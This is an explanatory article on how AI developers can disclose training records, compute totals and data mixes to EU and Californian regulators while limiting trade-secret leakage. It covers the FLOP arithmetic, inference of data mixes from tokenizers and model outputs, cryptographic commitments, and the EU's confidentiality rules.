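# Disclosing AI training records to regulators while protecting trade secrets

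## Training records, regulators and trade secrets

A training record is any log, manifest or other file made while training an AI model that shows what data, code, hardware and settings went into it. Since August 2025, European Union law has imposed duties on developers that concern facts these records can establish, chiefly how much computation was used to train a model and what material it was trained on. The records also contain much of what developers least want competitors to see. Selective disclosure means showing the part of a record that supports a claim while withholding the rest. A developer might do this under a legal duty of confidentiality, with cryptography, through an outside auditor, or by letting the regulator query data that stays under the developer's control.

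### What the records contain

Training a large language model means feeding it text in batches and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after every batch. Engineers count the text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and call one batch with its adjustment a step. Training records include a data manifest, which lists the files used, usually with their sources, licences, token counts and shares of the mix. The step log has a line for each step that identifies the batch and records the settings and the model's error at that point. Hardware records show how many chips ran, of what type, for how many hours and how heavily they were used. Checkpoints are copies of the parameters that the developer saves at intervals so that a crashed run can resume, and the last one is more or less the finished product.

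A regulator that only wants to check compute needs only a small part of the training records. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a short file containing the cluster specifications for each phase of training, the utilisation rates, the training time, the architecture with its parameter counts, and the method behind the developer's own estimate. They would also accept averages over the whole cluster in place of a log for each chip, because at 100,000 chips something breaks about every half hour, which makes individual logs unwieldy. This is sensible, but it means that even an honest developer submits a written summary and keeps the underlying logs.

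Developers use these records to support two kinds of claim. A compute claim is about how many arithmetic operations a training run used, and often about which side of a legal threshold that total falls on. A data claim is about whether the developer trained on certain data, or in what proportion. Compute claims depend on a single number, which can be worked out in more than one way. Data claims are often negative ("we did not train on these novels"), and one missing line in a manifest of millions of lines can hide that the claim is false.

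### Compute thresholds and the worked example

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate outputs such as language. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amending regulation of July 2026 mainly moved the deadlines for high-risk systems and left the Act's core requirements unchanged. Erben and colleagues would raise the upper threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they think 10^25 covers too many models of earlier generations.

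For a dense model, one that uses every parameter on every token, the usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, and each parameter costs about one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2N. The backward pass works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much, 4N. The formula leaves out part of the cost of the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count. In a mixture-of-experts model, which switches on only some of its parameters for each token, N covers only the active ones.

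Take an invented run, which will serve as the example from here on: a dense model with 2×10^11 parameters (200 billion) and 10^13 training tokens (ten trillion). Then

C = 6 × (2×10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP

which is 20% over the EU's line. The developer takes a million steps, so each step covers 10^7 tokens and costs 1.2×10^19 FLOP.

Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved gives the same figure. An Nvidia H100 peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that peak. At 40%, 10,000 of these chips would perform 4×10^18 FLOP per second. One step of the invented run would take three seconds, and the whole run would take about 35 days.

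The parameter formula uses the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D), which developers tend to guard. The hardware formula uses the cluster's size and utilisation. Erben and colleagues judge these to be less sensitive, and a cloud provider can partly confirm them, though a rival can learn something even from bare totals. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for regulation, but want developers to report both so that the regulator can compare them.

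Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That tolerance is far too wide for the invented run. If the developer understated its token count by a fifth, it would report 9.6×10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and a hardware estimate of 1.2×10^25 would look like ordinary disagreement between the methods. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing reported figures cannot detect fraudulent reporting. To verify the figures directly, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

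The total also depends on which compute is counted. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) includes the compute that a developer spends on generating synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the compute for all 100. The guidelines exclude evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Erben and colleagues recommend also excluding reusable synthetic data, so experts disagree on the definition. Under the Commission's version, a developer that spends 9×10^24 FLOP on the training run and 1.5×10^24 FLOP on generating private synthetic data exceeds the threshold. The training run's step log would not show this, because the data generation is logged under a separate job, perhaps on another cluster.

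### Data claims and levels of disclosure

Nothing like 6ND exists for data claims. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, sort disclosures about training data by what the developer actually produces. Their scheme, with the invented run filled in, looks like this:

| Level of disclosure | What the developer provides | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Descriptions of the datasets and of how the developer obtained them: sources, processing, licences, consent, vendors | A statement that the 10^13 tokens include licensed books and no personal data |
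| Membership answers | A yes or no to the question whether a given document is in the training data | "No" for one named novel |
| Subsets | Some of the data itself | The 10^7 tokens of a single step |
| Full access | The whole dataset | All 10^13 tokens, about 40 terabytes at four bytes a token |

Current transparency laws mostly require only summaries of training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post high-level summaries of their datasets, and the EU AI Act requires a public summary of training content. Shen and colleagues argue that such summaries often disclose too little for their stated purpose. For example, a novelist can't tell from a description like "publicly available online content" whether a company trained on her book.

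Whether a dataset contains a book depends on the definition of membership. An inspector who searches for matching text will miss a paraphrase or a translation, and Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reproduced passages whose word sequences did not occur in the training data. Under a string-matching definition, a developer could accurately say that a book was not in the dataset and still have trained on its substance.

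Outsiders who can access only the finished model find it harder to tell what it was trained on, since a model can memorise a text without ever producing it on request. If the developer discloses a sample as training data, a verifier (the regulator or an auditor acting for it) can test whether the developer used it, for example by comparing the probability the model assigns to the sample with the probability it assigns to text from outside the training set. Testing whether the developer disclosed everything is much harder, because the verifier has to know which undisclosed data to look for.

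### What each side fears

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The data mix and training settings of the invented run would probably qualify. Unlike a patent's protection, a trade secret's can be lost through a leak. A court can punish whoever leaked the data mix, but competitors would still know it.

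For a developer, giving training records to a regulator creates more ways for trade secrets to leak. A staff member may pass the records on, or hackers may find the regulator easier to break into than the company. If someone files a public-records request, an official who knows little about the technology has to decide which parts are commercially sensitive. If the regulator opens a formal case, a competitor involved in it may have a right to see the records. An outside expert hired to read the training logs may later work for a competitor and remember which settings worked, even without having copied anything.

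Developers also worry, less respectably, about being sued. Shen and colleagues point out that being open about training data invites copyright and privacy suits, so a company may rationally prefer to stay silent and pay the penalty, which is at most $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law. A regulator cannot easily tell whether a company is claiming trade secrecy because it fears rivals or because it fears plaintiffs. The stakes are higher for disclosure between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which basic facts, such as where the computers are and how powerful they are, could reveal strategically sensitive information.

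The regulator fears that the records it receives are false, incomplete or chosen to make the developer look good. A developer might cut 200,000 lines from the step log, leave a dataset out of the manifest, or offer only its cleanest data as a "sample". Shen and colleagues expect some developers to relabel, reprocess or cherry-pick datasets rather than use less sensitive material. They draw a comparison with food labelling, which inspired many of the transparency proposals for AI. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content, yet the agencies responsible stopped using random sampling as a check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, and lists audits, tamper-resistant software trails, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection as ways to provide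 that oversight.

So far, the EU relies mainly on fines to get accurate information from developers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal information requests in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. These requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether the recipients had to reply, but a request to a provider of a general-purpose model must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can fine such a provider up to 3% of its global annual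 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a serious sum for a large developer, but the Commission can fine a developer for a false answer only if someone discovers that it was false.

### Hashes and commitments

One of the regulator's concerns is that a developer will edit its records after learning what the regulator wants to see. Cryptographic hashing can address this concern with little computation. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint as the original.

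Suppose the developer of the invented run files the hash of its step log with the regulator on the day the run ends. This hash is a commitment, a value that fixes the content of the log without revealing it. Two years later, in a dispute, the developer opens the commitment by producing the log. The regulator recomputes the hash and compares it with the one on file, and if even one line has changed, the two will not match. With a plain hash, the developer has to produce the whole log. To open one line in a million, it needs a Merkle tree, an arrangement of hashes in which one value commits to many records. Files with easily guessed content need extra protection. If a file holds only a token count, for example, anyone with the hash could try likely counts until one matched, so the developer adds a long random number before hashing.

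All this protects the log only from the day of filing. If the developer had already falsified it, the commitment fixes the false version.

### Declared and undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish checking a declared amount of compute from finding training runs that the developer never declared, two tasks that discussions of verification tend to merge. The regulator can check a declared amount by comparing estimates or asking the cloud provider what the customer's machines were doing. To find undeclared runs, it has to look beyond the developer's files. It can keep a map of the big clusters, look for models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, protect employees who come forward, and require cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Most of this needs foreign cooperation, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

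Disclosing a training record, even in full, doesn't prove that no other records exist. If the developer disclosed the hypothetical run's entire log, the regulator would still not know whether a second run, on a rented cluster in another country, had contributed to the same model.

The questions to ask about any arrangement for disclosing training records are who can read the record, who could falsify it, and what remedy follows a breach. If the developer hands over everything under a promise of confidentiality, the regulator's staff and contractors can read the record, and so can anyone who breaks into the regulator's systems. The developer could falsify the record before submitting it, at the risk of a fine. If the record leaks, the developer has whatever claim the law allows against a public body. If the developer files only a hash of the record, the regulator has no readable copy to leak,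 but it learns nothing about the training run until the developer reveals the underlying record.

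## What compute totals, token counts and data mixes reveal to competitors

How much a leak harms the developer depends on which part of the training record leaks. A competitor can learn little from a compute total or a token count alone, but can combine the two to work out details the developer never disclosed. The data mix, meaning which sources the developer trained on and how much of each, can save a competitor months of experiments.

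### From two totals to the size of the model

Suppose a rival learns that the invented run took 1.2×10^25 FLOP and 10^13 tokens. Rearranging C = 6ND gives

N = C / 6D = (1.2×10^25) / (6×10^13) = 2×10^11

so the rival now has the parameter count as well. Any two of the three figures give the third.

The rival can then compare the run with published scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a model's error from its parameters and tokens. The best known, DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" result, implies that a developer with a fixed compute budget gets the lowest error at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the compute-optimal model for 1.2×10^25 FLOP has about 3.2×10^11 parameters and trains on 6.3×10^12 tokens. The invented run used 50 tokens per parameter, so its developer chose a model more than a third smaller and trained it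 on over 50% more text.

The likely reason is the cost of serving the model to customers. Answering a query takes only forward passes, which use about two operations per parameter per token, so the smaller model needs 4×10^11 FLOP per token and the recommended one would need 6.3×10^11. Over 10^13 tokens of customer traffic, the smaller model saves about 2.3×10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used for training. A rival could reasonably conclude that the developer expects heavy use and intends to compete on price.

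That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic behind it, because the developer may have run its own scaling experiments and found that a different ratio suited its data. Training on more than 20 tokens per parameter is also common now. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8×10^25 FLOP by the same formula, was trained on about 39. A rival therefore learns little from seeing that a developer departed from the rule, but more from the size of the departure.

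### Where the arithmetic misleads

For a mixture-of-experts model, a rival can estimate only the number of active parameters from the compute and token totals. A model with 2×10^11 active parameters might store five or ten times as many, and the stored number determines how much memory each copy needs. The rival would have a fair idea of the computation per token but could badly misjudge the hardware needed to serve the model. The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter also doesn't carry over directly, because it comes from dense models.

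Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the ones that score well, adds compute without adding to the count of pretraining tokens. Suppose 3×10^24 of the 1.2×10^25 FLOP went to reinforcement learning, leaving 9×10^24 for pretraining, and the model has 1.5×10^11 parameters. A rival that divided the full total by six times the token count would overestimate the model's size by a third. Synthetic data causes the same error if the total includes the compute used to generate it, as the European Commission's total does, because discarded samples add to the compute but not to the token count.

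Failed runs can inflate a total in the same way if the developer counts them. If it leaves them out, the total covers only the final run and is a poor guide to the development budget. Shen and colleagues point out that developers train many iterations of a model and may release only the last. Token counts are also ambiguous, because they may or may not include repeated passes over the same data. A developer that reports 5×10^12 distinct tokens and trains on each of them twice has processed 10^13, and a rival that used the smaller figure to estimate the model's size would get twice the true value.

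These errors partly protect the developer, but a breakdown of the compute total removes that protection. Once the developer lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and data generation separately, the rival can use the pretraining figure alone and divide correctly. A regulator needs the same breakdown to check the total.

### Why the weights matter more than the names

A data mix has three parts: the sources, the weight of each source (its share of the training tokens) and the number of times the developer repeats it. If a rival knows the weight w of a source and its size U in tokens, it can work out the number of passes:

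passes = wD / U

Suppose the hypothetical run drew 5% of its 10^13 training tokens from a public collection of 10^11 tokens. That is 5×10^11 tokens, or five passes through the collection. The rival learns, without paying for the experiments itself, that the developer thought this source worth repeating five times.

Competitors can often guess which data sources a developer used, and many of those sources are public. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, states that the model was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens and that about 70% of the corpus came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection, and it lists the Nemotron releases used. A rival could download the same files, but it would still need proportions for the 19 datasets in the initial mixture and a schedule for changing them, because the developers varied the proportions during training.

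Finding good mixture weights takes trial and error. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes these choices as needing extensive experiments that few organisations can afford. Training a trial model with 10^9 parameters on 2×10^10 tokens takes roughly 1.2×10^20 FLOP, as much as ten steps of the invented run, so a thousand trials would use 1% of the whole run's compute. Small trials don't always predict what happens in a large model, so the developer would also need some bigger ones, plus the staff to run them. A rich competitor could pay for this itself, so the stolen weights would mainly save it time, but a smaller company might get a mix that it could never have found.

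### Inferring the mix from public tools and outputs

Developers often reveal part of the mix without meaning to. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and developers of closed models often publish theirs so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Most tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts with single bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of training text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The published tokenizer lists the merges in order. In the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon with a line break, and such an early merge of that pair suggests that the training text contained a lot of computer code.

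Hayase and colleagues turned this order into a set of inequalities. They collected sample text for each category of interest, such as French, code or books, and replayed the merges on it. At each step they counted how often every pair occurred in each category. If α_i is the unknown share of category i, and c_i(p) is the count of pair p in that category at that step, then the pair m that the algorithm actually merged must satisfy

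Σ α_i c_i(m) ≥ Σ α_i c_i(p) for every other pair p

Thousands of merges produce a huge number of these inequalities, which leave little room for the shares to vary. The samples are not the original training text, so some inequalities conflict. The method therefore permits violations and uses linear programming to find the shares that minimize the total violation.

The researchers tested the method on 100 tokenizers for each setting, each trained on 10 gigabytes of text in a known random mix. For mixes of five languages, the typical error (the square root of the reported mean squared error) was about 0.02 percentage points per share. For five kinds of source (web, books, Wikipedia, code and academic papers) it was 1.3 points, because English books and English web pages share most of their vocabulary. Random guessing was off by about 20 points. Accuracy fell when the samples used for the estimate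 were a poor match for the original text. With ten languages, using Wikipedia samples for tokenizers trained on general web text raised the typical error from 0.015 to 1.7 points.

The method estimated that the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 63% code and that GPT-4o's was 39% non-English text. However, a tokenizer's data mix may not match the model's. For Meta's first LLaMA model, the method inferred a tokenizer mix of 11% web text and 23% books, whereas Meta had reported that about 82% of the model's training data came from two web collections and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text from the model. A developer could do this deliberately to hide its mix, or reuse another company's tokenizer.

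*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) describes the 2024 output as coarse and looks for estimates at the level of single tokens. Other researchers have tried to identify the sources themselves. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced tests of whether a particular dataset was in a tokenizer's training text, and Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, improved on them by concentrating on rare tokens. Common words get their own tokens whatever the developer trains on, but a rare string gets one only if something in the corpus used it often enough. If a dataset is full of strings that are rare elsewhere but have their own tokens, it was probably in the corpus. Jain and colleagues also tested defences such as dropping low-count tokens and randomising the order of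 merges, but all of them still leaked information about the training data at the vocabulary sizes that commercial models use.

A rival can also estimate the data mix from the model's output. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) prompted models with neutral text, sorted the output by domain with a classifier, and corrected for the classifier's known mistakes. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the true mix, where 100% means every share is right. On six broad domains, the estimates scored about 95% for three of four models and 79% for the fourth. Scores fell to 62–66% on 17 domains and to 30% on 87 programming languages.

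Even the 95% score is less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from web text, which the method put at 84% of the training data for the open model OLMo-1B when the true share was 81%. The method underestimated scientific papers by a factor of 25, putting them at 0.09% when the true share was 2.3%. A rival would want to find exactly this kind of source, a small one that the developer has deliberately weighted up. Luo and colleagues add that heavy training after pretraining may distort the estimates, and most commercial models have undergone such training.

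The broad split between web text, code and other languages is at best a weak secret, but the weights of individual sources remain a fairly strong one. Regulators can use the same methods as competitors to infer a developer's data mix. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) treats these methods as a rough outside check on closed models, and an agency could compare a declared mix with an inferred one without seeing any training records.

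### Exact totals, rounded totals, bands and thresholds

The developer can limit what a rival learns by giving a less precise figure. The table assumes the rival already knows the hypothetical run's token count, which is an unfavorable case for the developer.

| What the developer discloses | What the rival infers about the parameter count | Can a reader tell whether the run exceeded 10^25 FLOP? |
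|---|---|---|
| Exact total: 1.2×10^25 | 2×10^11 | Yes |
| Total rounded to one figure: 1×10^25 | Between 1.6×10^11 and 2.5×10^11 | No |
| Band: 10^25 to 10^26 | Between 1.7×10^11 and 1.7×10^12 | Yes |
| "Yes" to the question "more than 10^25?" | More than 1.7×10^11 | Yes |

Rounding a compute total to one significant figure still gives a competitor a good estimate of the model's size, yet it hides whether the total exceeds the legal threshold, because 1×10^25 could stand for anything from 9.5×10^24 to 1.5×10^25. Reporting a band with one edge at the threshold reveals less and settles the legal question. A yes-or-no answer on whether the total exceeds the threshold reveals the least, although a series of answers for different thresholds would gradually narrow down the total.

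Bands also make a claim harder to check. A regulator can compare an exact total with the hardware records, but almost any set of records will fit a tenfold range. This is a reason to give the regulator the exact figure and publish only the band. The developer then has to rely on the regulator to keep the exact figure secret.

### What California and the EU make public

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, a developer must post a summary covering twelve categories:

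- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
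- the period of collection
- the dates of first use
- any use of synthetic data

California's training-data disclosure law lets developers give the number of data points as a general range, and none of its disclosure categories covers how heavily each source is weighted. The first category could expose a developer's list of sources, but OpenAI and Anthropic both answered in general terms without naming specific datasets. xAI has still sued California, claiming that the law forces it to disclose trade secrets.

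The EU's public summary follows a fixed form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents as a "common minimal baseline". The form has three size bands for text: less than a billion tokens, a billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. The invented run's 10^13 tokens are exactly at the boundary between the top two. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000 and the top one has no upper limit, so neither would help a rival much. The form has no field for compute, so a rival that read only the summary couldn't divide total compute by the token count.

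OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed form can contain. OpenAI ticks the top size band for text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources". The most useful detail for a competitor is probably that OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but a competitor would have guessed that.

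The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, and many developers published nothing during that year. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed the only five summaries it could find in March 2026, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

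This changed quickly as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the deadline. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, reported 39 summaries and 20 apparently missing ones in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The group's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with another 46 models that seem to need one. OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta have all now published summaries. The group gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gives one summary from the small French developer Pleias an A+ for both.

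Developers who previously did not comply now provide documents, but vague ones. Competitors seem unlikely to learn much from most of them, and the people they were meant for, such as copyright holders, also learn little.

### How much harm, and for how long

Developers' claims that disclosure would harm them are weakest for compute and token totals. Motif 3's developers published its token count, and Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to compute its training FLOP. These disclosures suggest that a total alone has little competitive value. However, both companies release their models openly and compete on different terms, so a closed developer might still lose something by disclosing its totals.

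Outsiders also estimate what closed developers withhold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, publishes estimates of training compute for many of them. If an outside estimate of the invented run's compute were accurate to within a factor of three either way, the true total could lie anywhere from 4×10^24 to 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and the implied model size anywhere from 7×10^10 to 6×10^11 parameters. Disclosing the exact total would reduce each range to a single value. The harm from disclosure comes from that added precision, so it is real but much smaller than it would be if nobody had an estimate.

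Parameter counts, token counts and cluster sizes also probably lose most of their competitive value once the next model is out. OpenAI completed its summary for GPT-5.2 a day after the date on its summary for the newer GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra followed five weeks later. A rival that learned the exact size of GPT-5.2 at that point would have learned about a product that OpenAI had already replaced. Rivals can see a developer's bet on serving costs in its prices even sooner. If a regulator held the counts and cluster sizes back for a year or so, it would remove most of the harm.

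Mixture weights should stay useful longer, though not indefinitely, because each set suits particular versions of particular datasets and the developer will adjust it as the sources change. Knowledge of how to make the mix stays useful longer still, because developers can carry it from one model to the next. It includes how they filter a web crawl, how they generate and select synthetic data, and which experiments failed. Developers' behaviour fits this ranking. Shen and colleagues note that even companies that release their models' parameters, such as DeepSeek, keep their datasets to themselves, and that little is known about which data made its R1 model good at mathematics and code.

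Source names don't fit the ranking well. Developers guard them closely, even though they are worth less to a rival than the weights and a rival can sometimes test for them through the tokenizer. Exclusive contracts explain some of this, since a competitor who learns a supplier's name knows whom to outbid. Lawsuits probably explain more. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and AIAL found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had scraped. A copyright claim doesn't lapse when the next model comes out, so disclosing a source name can still create legal risk for the developer long after competitors have any use for it.

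## How the European Commission must protect what developers submit

A developer can complete the EU's public summary without revealing its compute total or its mixture weights, but the AI Office can ask for both privately. The developer must then rely on the Commission to keep them secret. The AI Act imposes a general duty of confidentiality. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the procedure for evaluating models and for cases that may end in a fine, and it determines who can read a training record once it becomes evidence.

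### From documentation to a formal request

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, requires a provider to document how it trained and tested its model and to give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include where the training data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and how much compute the training used. The annex doesn't require the weight of each source. Openly released models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The invented run is over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so its developer probably couldn't use the exemption even if it released the finished model openly.

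The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) gives more detail for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories agree to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. When the AI Office asks for particular elements, they supply only those elements. They also agree to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations". This commitment covers file corruption but not deliberate rewriting by the developer, which the regulator could detect only if it already held a hash of the original.

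*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text, lets the Commission formally request this documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The AI Office could use this power to ask for mixture weights. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first requests on 26 August 2026, which is consistent with one of the two dates given for them, 24 August, but not with the other, 29 August. Besides the questions about training summaries, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. In October, the EU's technology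 commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies asked for information and that several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

The August requests probably obliged companies to answer, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a recipient need not answer a simple request about an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly. But under Article 91, a provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested". Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request before it fines a company for not answering, so ignoring the first may carry little risk.

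### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78 of the EU AI Act covers everything the authorities obtain in this way. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, and expressly protects trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must secure the data adequately and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

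The deletion duty may take a long time to have any effect. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, though the total normally cannot exceed ten years. The Commission could plausibly argue that it needs to keep a training log for most of that time.

Confidentiality also has exceptions. Article 78 refers to the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which permits some disclosures by journalists and by people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed agreements guaranteeing adequate confidentiality.

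Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union imposes a separate duty of professional secrecy on the members, officials and other staff of EU institutions. It forbids them to disclose protected information, particularly about companies, their business relations and their costs, and it continues to bind them after they leave. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), a competition case, the EU's General Court gave three conditions for information to qualify:

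- only a limited number of people know it
- its disclosure could seriously harm the person who supplied it or someone else
- the interest that disclosure would harm objectively deserves protection

The mixture weights of the invented run should meet all three, though perhaps not indefinitely. In *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017), another competition case, the Court of Justice held that commercial information normally counts as historical after five years unless its owner shows that it is still essential to its business. Few mixture weights would still have much commercial value by then.

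### Access to the model itself

If the documentation leaves a question unanswered, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. Article 2 of the European Commission's procedural regulation lists the types of access it may demand. The most limited is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the evaluator send prompts and receive answers, as a customer would. The Commission may also demand the source code, the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Its access may be as broad as that of the provider's own employees.

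This list does not include training logs or data manifests. The Commission could argue that employee-level access covers them, since some employees can open them. But the power concerns access to a model, and a request for documents under Article 91 is a more natural way to get the step log of the invented run. Employee-level access would still help the Commission check a log, because an evaluator with the parameters and the code could test whether a disclosed sample looks like data the model was trained on.

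Most outside evaluators get far less access. In its response to the draft regulation, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, cites research showing that developers typically restrict evaluators to an API. They can't examine a model's parameters or internal activity, which limits how rigorous their work can be and how much others can trust it.

Article 2 also lets the Commission require the provider to disable any logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The Commission has good reason to do this, because a developer that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn what they were testing for and could train the model to pass. But if logging is disabled and the model's parameters later appear on a rival's servers, the developer will have no record of its own showing which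 files the evaluators opened. A sealed log kept by a third party would address both concerns, but the regulation doesn't provide for one.

### Outside experts who work for the Commission

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and Article 3 of the Commission's regulation sets the conditions. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier appointments by the Commission, and any contracts with the provider concerned or with another provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, so the Commission could still appoint someone who did paid work for a competitor six months ago if it judged the connection harmless.

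Experts must promise confidentiality under Article 78 and observe professional secrecy under Article 339, and they must maintain adequate security throughout the appointment. The provider can submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert lacks the necessary independence or competence. To get an expert removed on that ground, it has to prove the point "manifestly and unequivocally", and even then the Commission only *may* end the appointment. (The clause also cites the wrong paragraph, which suggests some haste in the drafting.)

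The rules cover the year before an expert's appointment but do not restrict what the expert does afterwards. An expert who studied the training settings of the invented run could join a rival a month later. The duty of secrecy would still apply, but the developer would struggle to show that the rival chose its next settings based on the expert's memory and not on its own experiments.

### A rival's data mix in someone else's case

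The risk to a trade secret increases when a record becomes evidence against another company. A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence as part of its defence, and that evidence may belong to a competitor.

Suppose Alpha, the developer of the invented run, once bought a bundle of text from a data broker, and a competitor, Beta, bought the same bundle. Alpha found pirated novels in it, removed them before training, and recorded this in its data manifest. The Commission suspects that Beta falsely denied having pirated novels in its own data, and opens a case. Alpha volunteers its manifest as evidence. The manifest also shows the weight of every source in the mix, including the public collection that Alpha repeated five times.

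Alpha's protection depends partly on whether it volunteered the manifest. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from a provider to assess that provider's own compliance, so it seems a poor basis for compelling Alpha to help prove a case against Beta. When the Commission obtains a company's documents for a case, Article 9 of the Commission's regulation requires it to tell the company that others may get access to them. A company that supplied the documents voluntarily counts as having agreed to that access.

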